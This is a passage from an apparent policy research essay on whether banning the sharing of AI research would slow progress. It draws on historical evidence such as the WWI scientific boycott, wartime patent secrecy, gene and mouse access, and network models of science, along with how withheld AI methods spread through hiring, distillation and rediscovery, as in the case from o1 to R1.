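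Epoch AI points out that models recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little. Better data can explain that improvement, but scale-dependence cannot. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and studied no innovations after 2023, so their 88 percent figure describes the era of pre-training and may not hold for reasoning models. Forethought thinks the training of reasoning models probably depends on scale too, but says nobody has conclusive evidence.

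### A few large insights or many small ones

In 2008, Yudkowsky debated the sources of AI progress with the economist Robin Hanson on their shared blog. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could put one project far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements, spread over many groups that copy and trade with each other.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gives an example that favours Hanson. In 2012, AlexNet greatly improved the recognition of objects in photographs. Karpathy (2022), in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, notes that its design and training method would have looked very familiar to a researcher in 1989. Between those dates, engineers had improved chips and hard drives, and others had collected and labelled millions of pictures. He credits tens of thousands of smaller advances rather than a "single big eureka moment".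 Few of those advances were findings about AI, and many were products on open sale, so a ban on communication among AI researchers would not have covered them.

Measurements of language models seem to fit Yudkowsky's picture better. A single change of architecture, the switch to the transformer, accounts for 72 percent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. But no one project kept the lead. Google published the transformer, and the architecture's advantage grew with compute, which several companies could buy.

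A ban would work best if progress depended on perhaps five or ten findings that nobody could avoid and that different groups would make. It would be less promising if progress depended on a single last insight, which secrecy cannot delay, or on thousands of small improvements, since most groups can do without any one of them. Attention and the transformer fit the first description. Of the later steps, scaling laws and human feedback fit it poorly, because other groups had found similar regularities or could use other methods.

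### A new paradigm from small experiments

Steven Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI. His 2025 argument about small published experiments assumes that those experiments will lead to a new paradigm, a different kind of learning algorithm. This algorithm would not get its abilities from large amounts of training data, and it would need very little compute to reach human-level intelligence from scratch.

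Byrnes thinks algorithms for language models have improved slowly. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He checked this against nanochat, a small public project that matches GPT-2. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes roughly attributes this 600-fold drop to cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning algorithms (5), engineering (2.5) and better data (8). He stresses that he has no experience training such models.

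Byrnes concludes that once researchers know what they are trying to do, they soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. If so, a new paradigm could become powerful quickly, without a long series of further improvements. A ban would then have little effect after the first insight, and the case for it would depend on slowing the steps that lead to that insight.

Small experiments can reveal important ideas. The transformer already beat the LSTM by a factor of more than 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which a single modern AI chip can perform in seconds. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that other improvements may look modest or even harmful at small scale, so people with few chips would overlook them. The Chinchilla correction, for example, made little difference until training runs were huge, and finding it took many expensive runs.

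Nobody has shown that Byrnes's paradigm exists, and the history of language models can't settle whether it does, because he expects the next paradigm to work differently. If he is right, research would resemble the chain model much more than it does now, because many small groups would depend on each other's papers and few could get far alone.

### What a paper can't convey

A footnote in *AI 2040* separates improvements that spread easily, such as new architectures and better rules for adjusting parameters, from those that don't, such as large libraries of training environments. A training environment is a practice task with an automatic check, such as a faulty program and the tests it must pass. A paper can explain how to build one, but a rival still has to build thousands. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. Text that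 companies pay human experts to write is just as hard to pass on in a paper.

The footnote also lists the joint design of hardware and software. Other companies can use some of this work. FlashAttention, a published method of computing attention that moves less data within the chip, made some training runs three times faster, according to Byrnes. Much of the rest fits only one company's machines. Byrnes imagines a company that uses 60 percent of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, and drops to 40 percent because the connections between them become a bottleneck. Its engineers then get it back to 60 percent. A rival with different chips would have to solve its own version of the problem. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, includes such repairs in his estimate that algorithmic progress is about fourfold a year.

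Companies already do most of this work separately, so a ban on sharing would have little effect on it. The ban would have more effect on architectures, optimizers and methods of filtering text, which a competitor can copy from a paper.

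## What happens to research when scientists stop sharing?

Scientists have lost access to each other's findings before, through war, government orders and private ownership. Economists have compared the later work of these scientists with that of colleagues who lost less access.

### Science in two camps, 1914 to 1926

Papers that cite excellent recent research are more likely to become influential. This doesn't prove that reading excellent research improves a scientist's work, because highly productive scientists may mostly cite each other, as VoxEU's *The importance of frontier knowledge for the generation of ideas* points out. To separate cause from correlation, *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied scientists whom politics had cut off from foreign research.

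The First World War split the scientific world into an Allied camp, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. Towards the end of the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of their colleagues from the Central countries, which lasted until 1926. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s still about 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. Germany sent 174 delegates to the mathematicians' congress of 1908 and none to those of 1920 and 1924, because the organisers didn't invite any.

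Scientists soon lost track of the other side's work. References to the other side's research from the previous five years fell by about 85 percent, relative to references to research from home. Scientists cited the enemy's prewar papers no less than before, so the fall was probably because they had not seen the newer papers, rather than because of national hatred.

Iaria and colleagues then looked at output. They followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914 and counted each one's papers in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. From prewar references, they worked out whose frontier research each field in each country had relied on. The frontier here means papers that ended up among the most cited in their field, counting citations up to the present. American biochemists and biologists show the contrast:

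| References to frontier research before the war | From home | From other Allied countries | From Central countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biochemists | 56 percent | 12 percent | 32 percent |
| US biologists | 67 percent | 27 percent | 6 percent |

The biochemists and biologists lived through the same war in the same country, but the biochemists lost access to far more of the research they read. Estimates based on all the fields and countries imply that after 1914 the biochemists published 33 percent fewer papers a year relative to the biologists. Physicists in Italy, who depended on enemy research more than almost anyone, saw their output fall by 55 percent relative to a field that cited only frontier research from its own country. At those rates, the biochemists would need 1.5 times as long to produce the same number of papers, and the Italian physicists 2.2 times as long.

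Losing access to the best papers did the most harm. Losing a given share of references to the top 1 percent of research reduced output about twice as much as losing the same share of references to the top 3 percent. Since the top 3 percent includes the top 1 percent, papers just below the top must have contributed comparatively little. This fits the chain model's assumption that a few findings matter far more than the rest, and means a ban could fail by letting a few papers through. But the ranking relies on a century of citations, and a censor reading new papers would have to guess which ones belong at the top.

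Some of the missing papers would have introduced new concepts. Iaria and colleagues measured new concepts by counting words that had never appeared in the title of a scientific paper before, such as "isotope" and "superconductor". They estimated that American biochemists introduced 0.07 standard deviations fewer new words a year than biologists did. That drop is nearly half the average rate, which was about one new word per scientist every 25 years. Most scientists never introduce one.

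They also searched 2.5 million US patents for the new words. "Magnetron", which the physicist Albert Hull used in a title in 1923, appeared more than 9,500 times, because the device became the core of radar sets and microwave ovens. Use of biochemists' new words in later patents fell by 0.05 standard deviations relative to biologists', or roughly two fifths by the same conversion. The estimated drop in the chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination was about as large as the prewar chance itself, but its exact size is unreliable because the estimate rests on only 234 nominees.

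War disrupts science in many other ways, but the comparison removes any effects that were the same for all scientists in a given year, and a stricter version removes any that affected one field throughout a camp. The losses remain when Iaria and colleagues leave out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas. Obituaries show that scientists who relied on foreign research did not die in unusual numbers. The losses also appear within the United States, where no battles were fought. The estimated loss from being cut off from enemy research is about twice that from being cut off from research in friendly foreign countries, but this difference is less certain, because in the main results chance could explain it.

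A count of papers doesn't show the duplication that causes the delay in the chain model. If a German and an American both make the same discovery, they add two papers but advance science by only one step. The slowdown may therefore have been larger than the fall in papers. The estimates also don't measure the slowdown of science as a whole, because they compare scientists who lost a lot with scientists who lost less.

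Scientists who had depended on the other camp had still not caught up by 1930, after the boycott had ended. The camps' research had also drifted apart. After 1914, paper titles became much less similar to the other camp's titles, relative to titles from home, and the similarity returned to its prewar level only around 1930. Iaria and colleagues point out that this divergence isn't necessarily bad for science, since two camps following different ideas might discover more between them. In this case, though, the scientists who had lost access to the most research also produced less.

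### Patents under seal

Scientists who joined the boycott refused to meet, but anyone who obtained a German journal could still read it. A ban with criminal penalties has a closer precedent in the Second World War, when the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, including applications for radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies how the orders affected the firms that received them and the inventors who might have built on the hidden work. It excludes the patents of the atomic bomb project, which stayed secret after the war.

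Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, so secret patents eventually attracted more citations than open ones, and a simple comparison would make secrecy look beneficial. Gross instead relied on the government lifting nearly all the remaining secrecy orders on a single day, 30 November 1945. Secret applications from 1940 or 1941 took about two and a half years longer to become public patents than open applications in the same field, while those from 1945 had hardly any extra delay. If secrecy holds back later inventors, it should have reduced citations more for the early applications, relative to open patents of the same age.

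They did. Among inventions by firms without contracts from the government's main wartime research agency, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than secret patents filed in 1940. They also received about 1.65 times as many citations. (Patent examiners added most citations in that period, so a citation shows that a later invention was closely related to an earlier one, and doesn't prove that its inventor had read about it.)

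The difference came mainly from patents that other inventors filed three or four years after the original. After that, inventors cited the long-hidden patents about as often as the others. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-up inventions was missing, but that the ideas were not permanently forgotten. This looks like the effect of a long delay in sharing, where work on the next step starts late and then continues normally.

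Secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to inventions by the agency's contractors. These firms could ask permission to show a secret invention to trusted partners who needed it for development or manufacture. The government also bought their work. A ban that lets approved groups talk to each other may therefore do little to slow them.

Some firms gave up on the fields in which they had received secrecy orders. A firm whose wartime applications in a field were all under secrecy orders was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s than a firm with almost none under orders. For firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the difference was 67 points. Part of the effect persisted until 1960. The firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents, but Gross thinks large firms would then have shown the bigger drop, and they were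 less affected. The Schumpeterian worry is that openness reduces the incentive to invent, but here secrecy reduced it, because small inventors lost the right to profit from their work along with the right to publish it.

The orders also kept inventions off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from patent titles. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a catalogue, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

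The inventions seem to have stayed secret. Until 1945, words from the titles of secret patents appeared in other patents and in a large collection of scanned books no more often than other new words did. Their use then jumped. If outsiders had quickly made the same discoveries and written about them, the words would have spread earlier.

Gross's study can't isolate the effect of restricting communication, because a secrecy order withheld the patent and blocked sales as well as disclosure. It also can't show whether invention as a whole slowed. The fields with the most secrecy orders, such as radar, grew quickly both before and after the war. Inventors who couldn't build on a secret invention may have worked on something else, which would make the loss to the country smaller than the loss to the field.

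Some legal scholars doubt that patents teach inventors much, because the same information is often available elsewhere and lawyers write patents to reveal as little as they can. A wartime secrecy order kept a patent unpublished and also forbade the inventor to explain the idea in any other way. Evidence from these orders is therefore more relevant to a ban on communication than studies of patent publication are.

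### Genes and mice

Some research is shared, but only on its owner's terms. Around 2000, the Human Genome Project, a public consortium, and Celera, a private company, were both sequencing human DNA. NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* explains that because they used different methods, each sequenced some genes before the other. The public project released its sequences freely, while Celera restricted the use and redistribution of its data and charged companies for access. Celera's restrictions on a gene lasted up to two years and ended when the public project sequenced that gene too.

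In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared the two sets of genes and found that Celera's hold reduced later research and product development on its genes by 20 to 30 percent. The effect persisted after the genes became public, even though the restriction lasted two years at most. One explanation is that early research attracts more research. If scientists link a gene to a disease one year, others have a reason to study it the next.

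The comparison may be flawed because the two sets of genes may have differed in other ways, for instance if the public project started with genes that scientists already found interesting. Researchers put off by Celera's terms may also have switched to freely available genes, in which case total research fell by less than 20 to 30 percent. The result also doesn't apply to every kind of ownership. Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019) studied patents on human genes in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* and found no substantial effect on later research. A patent makes its content public, whereas Celera's contracts limited who could pass the data on.

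The opposite change happened in mouse research, where restrictions on sharing were loosened. Biologists breed mice with altered genes to study disease, and DuPont controlled two important techniques for making them. One produced mice prone to cancer, and the other, called Cre-lox, let researchers switch off a chosen gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont's terms limited how scientists could share the mice and gave the company a claim on products resulting from the research. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that made both kinds of mice much easier for academics to obtain.

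*Of Mice and Academics* (Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared later papers that built on the DuPont mice with papers that built on other engineered mice, whose terms had not changed. After the agreements, more new researchers began to work with the DuPont mice, and they explored a wider variety of questions. Scientists also kept creating new kinds of mice, which they might not have done if openness had removed the reward for it.

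The original papers on these mice were already public, so the agreements changed access to a tool, not to a finding. The nearest equivalent in AI is an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A ban that stopped researchers from publishing papers but allowed companies to release such models would not affect this source of progress.

### Settling too early on a wrong answer

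Sharing has helped so far, but it can also lead a whole field to make the same mistake. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed how this can happen, using a model economists had developed to study learning from neighbours.

In the model, scientists choose between an established method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one, which may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist starts with a guess about the new method. In every round, scientists use the method they think is better, see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. The rounds continue until opinions settle.

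Nobody tests a method they believe to be worse, so an unlucky series of trials can make scientists permanently abandon a new method that is better than the established one. In a fully connected community, everyone sees the same bad results and may switch to the established method at once. Nobody then gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the scientists form a ring in which each sees only two neighbours' results, the bad results spread slowly, so some scientists keep trying the new method long enough to discover that it works. In Zollman's simulations, the ring reached the right answer more often than the fully connected community, but took longer.

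A simplified example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose ten labs are interested in a better method, and a lab's first trial has a 20 percent chance of making it look worse. If they all trust the first published trial, there is a 20 percent chance that the field abandons the method. If each lab runs its own trial before hearing from the others, the field needs ten trials instead of one, but the chance that all ten labs get a misleading result and abandon the method is about one in ten million.

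*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) describes a historical case from research on stomach ulcers. Some doctors in the early twentieth century suspected that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 the physician Eddy Palmer published a study of stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients in which he found no such bacteria. Most researchers then dropped the idea and concentrated on stomach acid. In the early 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that Palmer had been wrong. If fewer people had heard of Palmer's study or believed it, somebody might have looked again sooner.

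According to the same paper, strong initial opinions can also protect a field from agreeing too early. Scientists who hold them keep testing their favourite methods even after disappointing results, so full communication does less harm. Stubborn scientists who also communicate little do worst, because they may hold on to their differences almost indefinitely. Diversity of approaches helps only while the field still needs evidence, and eventually people have to act on what they have learned.

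*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) tests how widely Zollman's result holds by varying the model's settings. Limited communication gave a real advantage only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small experiments and two methods that differed only slightly. With more data or a larger difference between the methods, densely connected communities were about as reliable as sparsely connected ones and reached the answer sooner.

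### Groups that combine their discoveries

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested how limited contact affects people. Volunteers played a computer game in which they combined ingredients into increasingly effective remedies and could copy what others in their group had found. In some groups, players could see everyone's results, while in other groups of the same size, each player could see only some of the others' results at any one time.

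The game allowed two lines of improvement. A group could make good progress along either, but the best remedies needed products from both. In the fully connected groups, players quickly copied whoever was most successful, so nearly everyone followed the same line and nobody developed the other. The partly connected groups kept both lines going for longer. When players from different lines came into contact, they could combine their products, and some reached complex remedies that no fully connected group produced.

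The task favours partial contact by design, because Derex and Boyd made the best solutions depend on two lines that a group could easily neglect. With only one line to follow, copying the leader would have done no harm. The experiment still shows that people copy enough to abandon a useful alternative, which is only an assumption in Zollman's model. It doesn't support total silence, because a player who never saw anyone else's results would have had to develop both lines alone, as in the chain model.

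### A contest with open and closed rules

Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani (2015) ran an experiment much closer to AI research, reported in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. They held a two-week contest on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete for prizes. Contestants worked on a problem from medical research, writing programs to quickly and accurately identify the pieces of genes from which the immune system builds its defences. A computer scored every entry.

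Boudreau and Lakhani randomly assigned the programmers to different rules, so differences in talent are unlikely to explain the results. Under one rule, programmers could read and reuse each other's code and see its score during the contest. Under another, they couldn't see each other's solutions until the contest ended.

With open code, fewer people took part and they put in less effort, as Schumpeter's worry would predict. The open group still produced better-performing programs because participants built on the best code available instead of starting from scratch.

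The open group also tried a narrower range of technical approaches. Once a good solution was visible, most people improved it, while programmers under the closed rule kept trying different approaches. The narrower search was good enough for a two-week contest, but the experiment can't show whether a less popular approach would have won with more time.

Unlike the contest, the mouse agreements increased the variety of research, because mice can be used to answer many questions and easier access brought in people with new ones. The contest had one question and one score, so contestants who could see the leading entry were drawn to the same approach. By the same logic, an open-weight model may widen AI research by giving outsiders something to experiment on, while a published record on a popular benchmark may narrow it.

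Whether sharing less helps or harms research depends on the problem. Sharing is most valuable when a good result is easy to recognise and the next step builds directly on it, as in the programming contest. Partial isolation helps when early evidence is weak and misleading, or when the best solution combines ideas that a crowd would neglect. In Zollman's simulations, when isolation makes a community more reliable, it also makes it slower. For people who want to delay AI, the added reliability is a drawback, because it makes the field more likely to eventually find a method that works.

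### What carries over to AI

AI researchers can often test an idea in days with an ablation on a small model. Quick tests make the field less likely to settle on a wrong answer for decades, because labs can check published results they doubt and soon see when a new method is better. The programming contest is the better guide to this kind of work, which suggests that a ban would slow progress.

Errors can last longer where checking is expensive. The flaw in OpenAI's scaling laws misled other developers for about two years before DeepMind corrected it, while Palmer's mistake lasted nearly thirty. If labs hadn't been sharing research, some might have avoided the flaw by working out their own formulas. But a lab that found the right formula would have kept it to itself, and the others might have gone on wasting compute for longer.

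AI has a small number of large companies, which weakens the comparison with the boycott. American biologists did relatively well after 1914 because most of the frontier research they used came from home. A frontier lab with a large research staff is in a similar position, as long as its own people may talk to each other. Academic groups and small companies are more like the Italian physicists, who relied heavily on others. A ban would therefore hurt these groups most and could increase the frontier labs' lead. Wartime secrecy orders likewise drove small firms out of a field more than large ones.

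The delay for a frontier lab is hard to estimate. Suppose a ban cut a lab's algorithmic progress by a third, as the boycott cut the biochemists' output. If half of the lab's progress came from growing compute, as in the earlier invented example, it would keep about 83 percent of its former pace, and five years of progress would take six. The delay would be shorter if the lab developed most of its methods itself, and longer if its staff had to repeat many of its rivals' discoveries.

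A delay in sharing research could do more harm in AI than it did in 1920s biochemistry. A good biochemistry paper stayed useful for years, so a German journal that arrived 100 days late was still worth reading. In AI, important new methods appear more often, so 100 days is a larger share of the time between them. The boycott also did damage long after journals began arriving faster again, which suggests that scientists missed the conversations as well as the papers. AI researchers who could read about each other's products but not meet might suffer a similar loss.

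A ban might even help the small, unconventional experiments from which Byrnes expects a new paradigm. As long as everyone can read about the latest successful model, many researchers will try to improve on it. Groups that knew less about each other's successes would copy less, and more of them might pursue unusual ideas. But if the new paradigm needed ideas from different groups, somebody would still have to combine them. In Derex and Boyd's game, players made the most complex remedies only because those who had worked apart eventually saw what the others had found.

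## How fast do withheld AI ideas spread?

During the Second World War, US secrecy orders hid some inventions for years. Since about 2023, the frontier AI labs have voluntarily kept many of their methods secret from each other, but they have usually come close to matching each other's models within months. A ban on sharing could cause a much longer delay only if it blocked the ways competitors now catch up.

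### What the labs keep to themselves

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training data, training method and compute. The company cited competition and safety. Its paper on GPT-3, three years earlier, had described nearly all of these details.

Other companies became secretive too. According to *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024), the release of ChatGPT led the top AI firms to ask employees to keep their results secret, and in some cases to stop publishing papers altogether. Google revealed little about how its Gemini models work. Meta was the exception. It published its research and let almost anyone use its Llama models. By April 2026 Meta was backing away from open models, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026), although it apparently still planned to release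 open versions "eventually".

Anthropic publishes its safety research but holds back findings that would make models more capable. Albergotti attributes this to competition, while Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. So at least one frontier lab has voluntarily adopted a mild version of the ban.

The Financial Times revealed Google DeepMind's publication rules in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind researchers. The extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a tougher review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind said at the time that it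 remained committed to publishing research. A six-month wait at every handover would stretch the five-year chain in the earlier example to at most seven years. Papers that the company never releases could cause a longer delay.

AI companies have remained secretive. In December 2025, Stanford University (2025) reported that the whole industry was opaque about training data and training compute, and had been for three years. A July 2026 preprint by John Ioannidis and his team at Stanford, described in Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, covers 317 AI companies valued at $1 billion or more. These companies led only 950 of the roughly 919,000 AI papers published worldwide in 2025. Only eight OpenAI researchers had written five or more papers, although the company employs about 4,500 people. Such counts are a crude guide to secrecy, because a company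 can publish many papers and still omit the methods behind its best models.

Most AI research has become more open over the same period. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers that came with code and used openly available data rose from 11 to 64 percent, while the number of papers grew tenfold. Companies' share of published AI research may have begun to shrink before ChatGPT was released. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry funded 11 percent of papers in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022, and suggests that cost-cutting may have contributed. Outsiders can therefore learn very little about how the best models work, even though they can learn a great deal about ordinary AI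 research.

### How competitors find out

Hiring is the most visible way withheld ideas spread. Researchers who leave every document behind can still remember which experiments failed. Nolan reports an analysis by Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who helped to invent the transformer and led work on Gemini, left Google for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's departure.

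Secrecy may encourage these moves. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's tighter publication rules may have removed one of its main attractions for scientists. The evidence is only that the rules tightened at about the same time as the moves. Staff who spoke to Nolan also mentioned higher pay, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public.

Employees of top labs usually say that secrecy makes no difference to progress, because people change jobs so quickly that the research might as well be public. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, was struck that Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, instead named the retreat from open research among the things holding AI back. Hassabis gave no estimate of its effect. Both views could be right about different groups. Frontier labs lose researchers to their rivals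 but also hire from them, while universities mostly lose people to industry and have to rely on what industry publishes.

Researchers at different companies also talk to each other, and nobody has measured how much they give away. *On closed-door safety research* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could also help labs share sensitive safety findings privately. A finding that never becomes public may therefore still reach the competitors best able to use it.

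Theft is harder to trace. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum the year before and taken details about the design of the company's technology. Also in 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about Google's AI computing systems. These cases are known only because someone noticed them, so they can't show how common theft is.

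A competitor can also use distillation, training its own model on a rival model's answers. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) from conversations with Claude. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1.

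DeepSeek tried distillation itself, using R1 to train smaller open-weight models made by Alibaba. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent and a smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent. On difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8 percent. Distillation thus works well for some abilities, but very small models can fall far short of the original.

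Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by several times, but less than tenfold. Developers probably still need large-scale training by trial and error to make a model reason well in many settings. Distillation also transfers an ability without the method that produced it. A company that can imitate Claude's reasoning may not know how Anthropic trained Claude, and the next breakthrough may require that knowledge.

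Sometimes the news that something works is all a competitor needs to reproduce it. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon matched once someone had broken it. A research director has to decide which of many uncertain ideas deserve chips and staff, and a competitor's release makes one of them look much safer. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

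Even with all these clues, followers still have a lot to find out. MiniMax and another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If copying gave them a complete recipe, they could skip most of those experiments.

Distillation and the four-minute-mile effect both depend on companies selling access to their models, so a government that wanted to stop them would have to restrict those sales too.

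### Finding it again

A group can also make a withheld discovery without any clue from the group that made it first. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that independent discovery by more than one scientist is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 such discoveries. Merton thought that many apparently unique discoveries would also have been made by other scientists if the first discoverer hadn't published. Scientists usually stop working on a problem when they read that somebody else has solved it, so historians record only one discoverer.

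Under a ban, the scientist would not read the news and would keep working. Researchers would then complete more rediscoveries, which would shorten the sharing lag but take up their time. We can't estimate from Merton's list how often this would happen, because it includes only repeated discoveries, and historians have no record of secrets that nobody rediscovered.

Cryptography offers a rare case in which the dates of both the secret and the public discoveries are known. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps another key that unlocks it. James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. In 1974 another colleague,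 Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to create a shared secret key over a line that anyone can listen to.

GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997, but outside researchers found the same ideas about 20 years earlier. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and Williamson's method in 1976, about six years after Ellis had the idea and two years after Williamson found the method. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who had read Diffie and Hellman's paper, found Cocks's method in 1977, four years after Cocks did.

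The case fits a simple chain model poorly, because the two methods appeared in opposite orders at GCHQ and in public. It also suggests that sharing saves time. GCHQ took more than three years to get from Ellis's idea to a working method, while outsiders took about one year to find one after Diffie and Hellman's paper. Cocks had only just joined GCHQ when he heard of the problem, and by his own account he solved it in an evening. If Ellis could have published, somebody like Cocks might have heard of the problem sooner.

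Four years is a long time in AI, but AI researchers also have more help rediscovering withheld ideas than cryptographers had in 1970. Few people outside intelligence agencies worked on cryptography then, and GCHQ sold no product that revealed what was possible. Tens of thousands of people now work on AI, and they can try a competitor's latest model the day it comes out.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that the model had learned to reason through trial and error, and that its scores improved with more training and more time to think. OpenAI withheld the training recipe. It also hid the model's chain of reasoning from users and showed them only a summary, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

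DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview, it released R1 with its parameters and a paper on the method. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Moonshot presented Kimi k1.5, a model trained in a similar way, on the same day as R1's release.

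DeepSeek had an important part of the method before o1-preview appeared. In February 2024, it published its rule for comparing answers within a group in a paper on mathematical reasoning. After R1's release, Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

It is uncertain how much OpenAI's work helped DeepSeek build R1. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but R1's base model was trained on large amounts of web text, which includes text generated by other companies' models. OpenAI hid o1's chain of reasoning, which would have made o1 harder to copy, since a competitor could collect only answers and summaries. It is plausible that o1's success persuaded DeepSeek to spend more on an approach it was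 already exploring, but only DeepSeek knows whether it did. The public record doesn't show whether gossip played any part.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits DeepSeek with moving to reasoning models faster than many American companies. All of those companies could read OpenAI's announcement and try o1, so something other than a lack of information held the slower ones back. Some may have lacked skill, and others may have been busy with other projects.

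*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. It describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, but finds that R1 didn't fully catch up with OpenAI's models. It also finds that an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters, took more than a year to match GPT-4.

The four months between the two releases may also be the wrong figure for the sharing lag, which starts when a group makes a finding. OpenAI must have made its finding before it released o1. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project called Q*, and in July 2024 on its successor, Strawberry, which aimed to improve reasoning. If the main idea behind o1 dates from 2023, DeepSeek's paper came at least a year later. But DeepSeek may itself have had the idea long before January 2025, and the release dates don't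 show when either company had it.

### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI has measured how long the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best models of any kind. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch found the last date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

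That figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so on the stricter test Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release.

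The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Followers therefore look further behind when the gap is measured by how long the leaders took to gain the same number of points.

The true gap may be larger still. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But people who run private tests often reach open-weight models through outside hosting services, which may run them badly and make the gap look bigger than it is. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so public comparisons can't include them.

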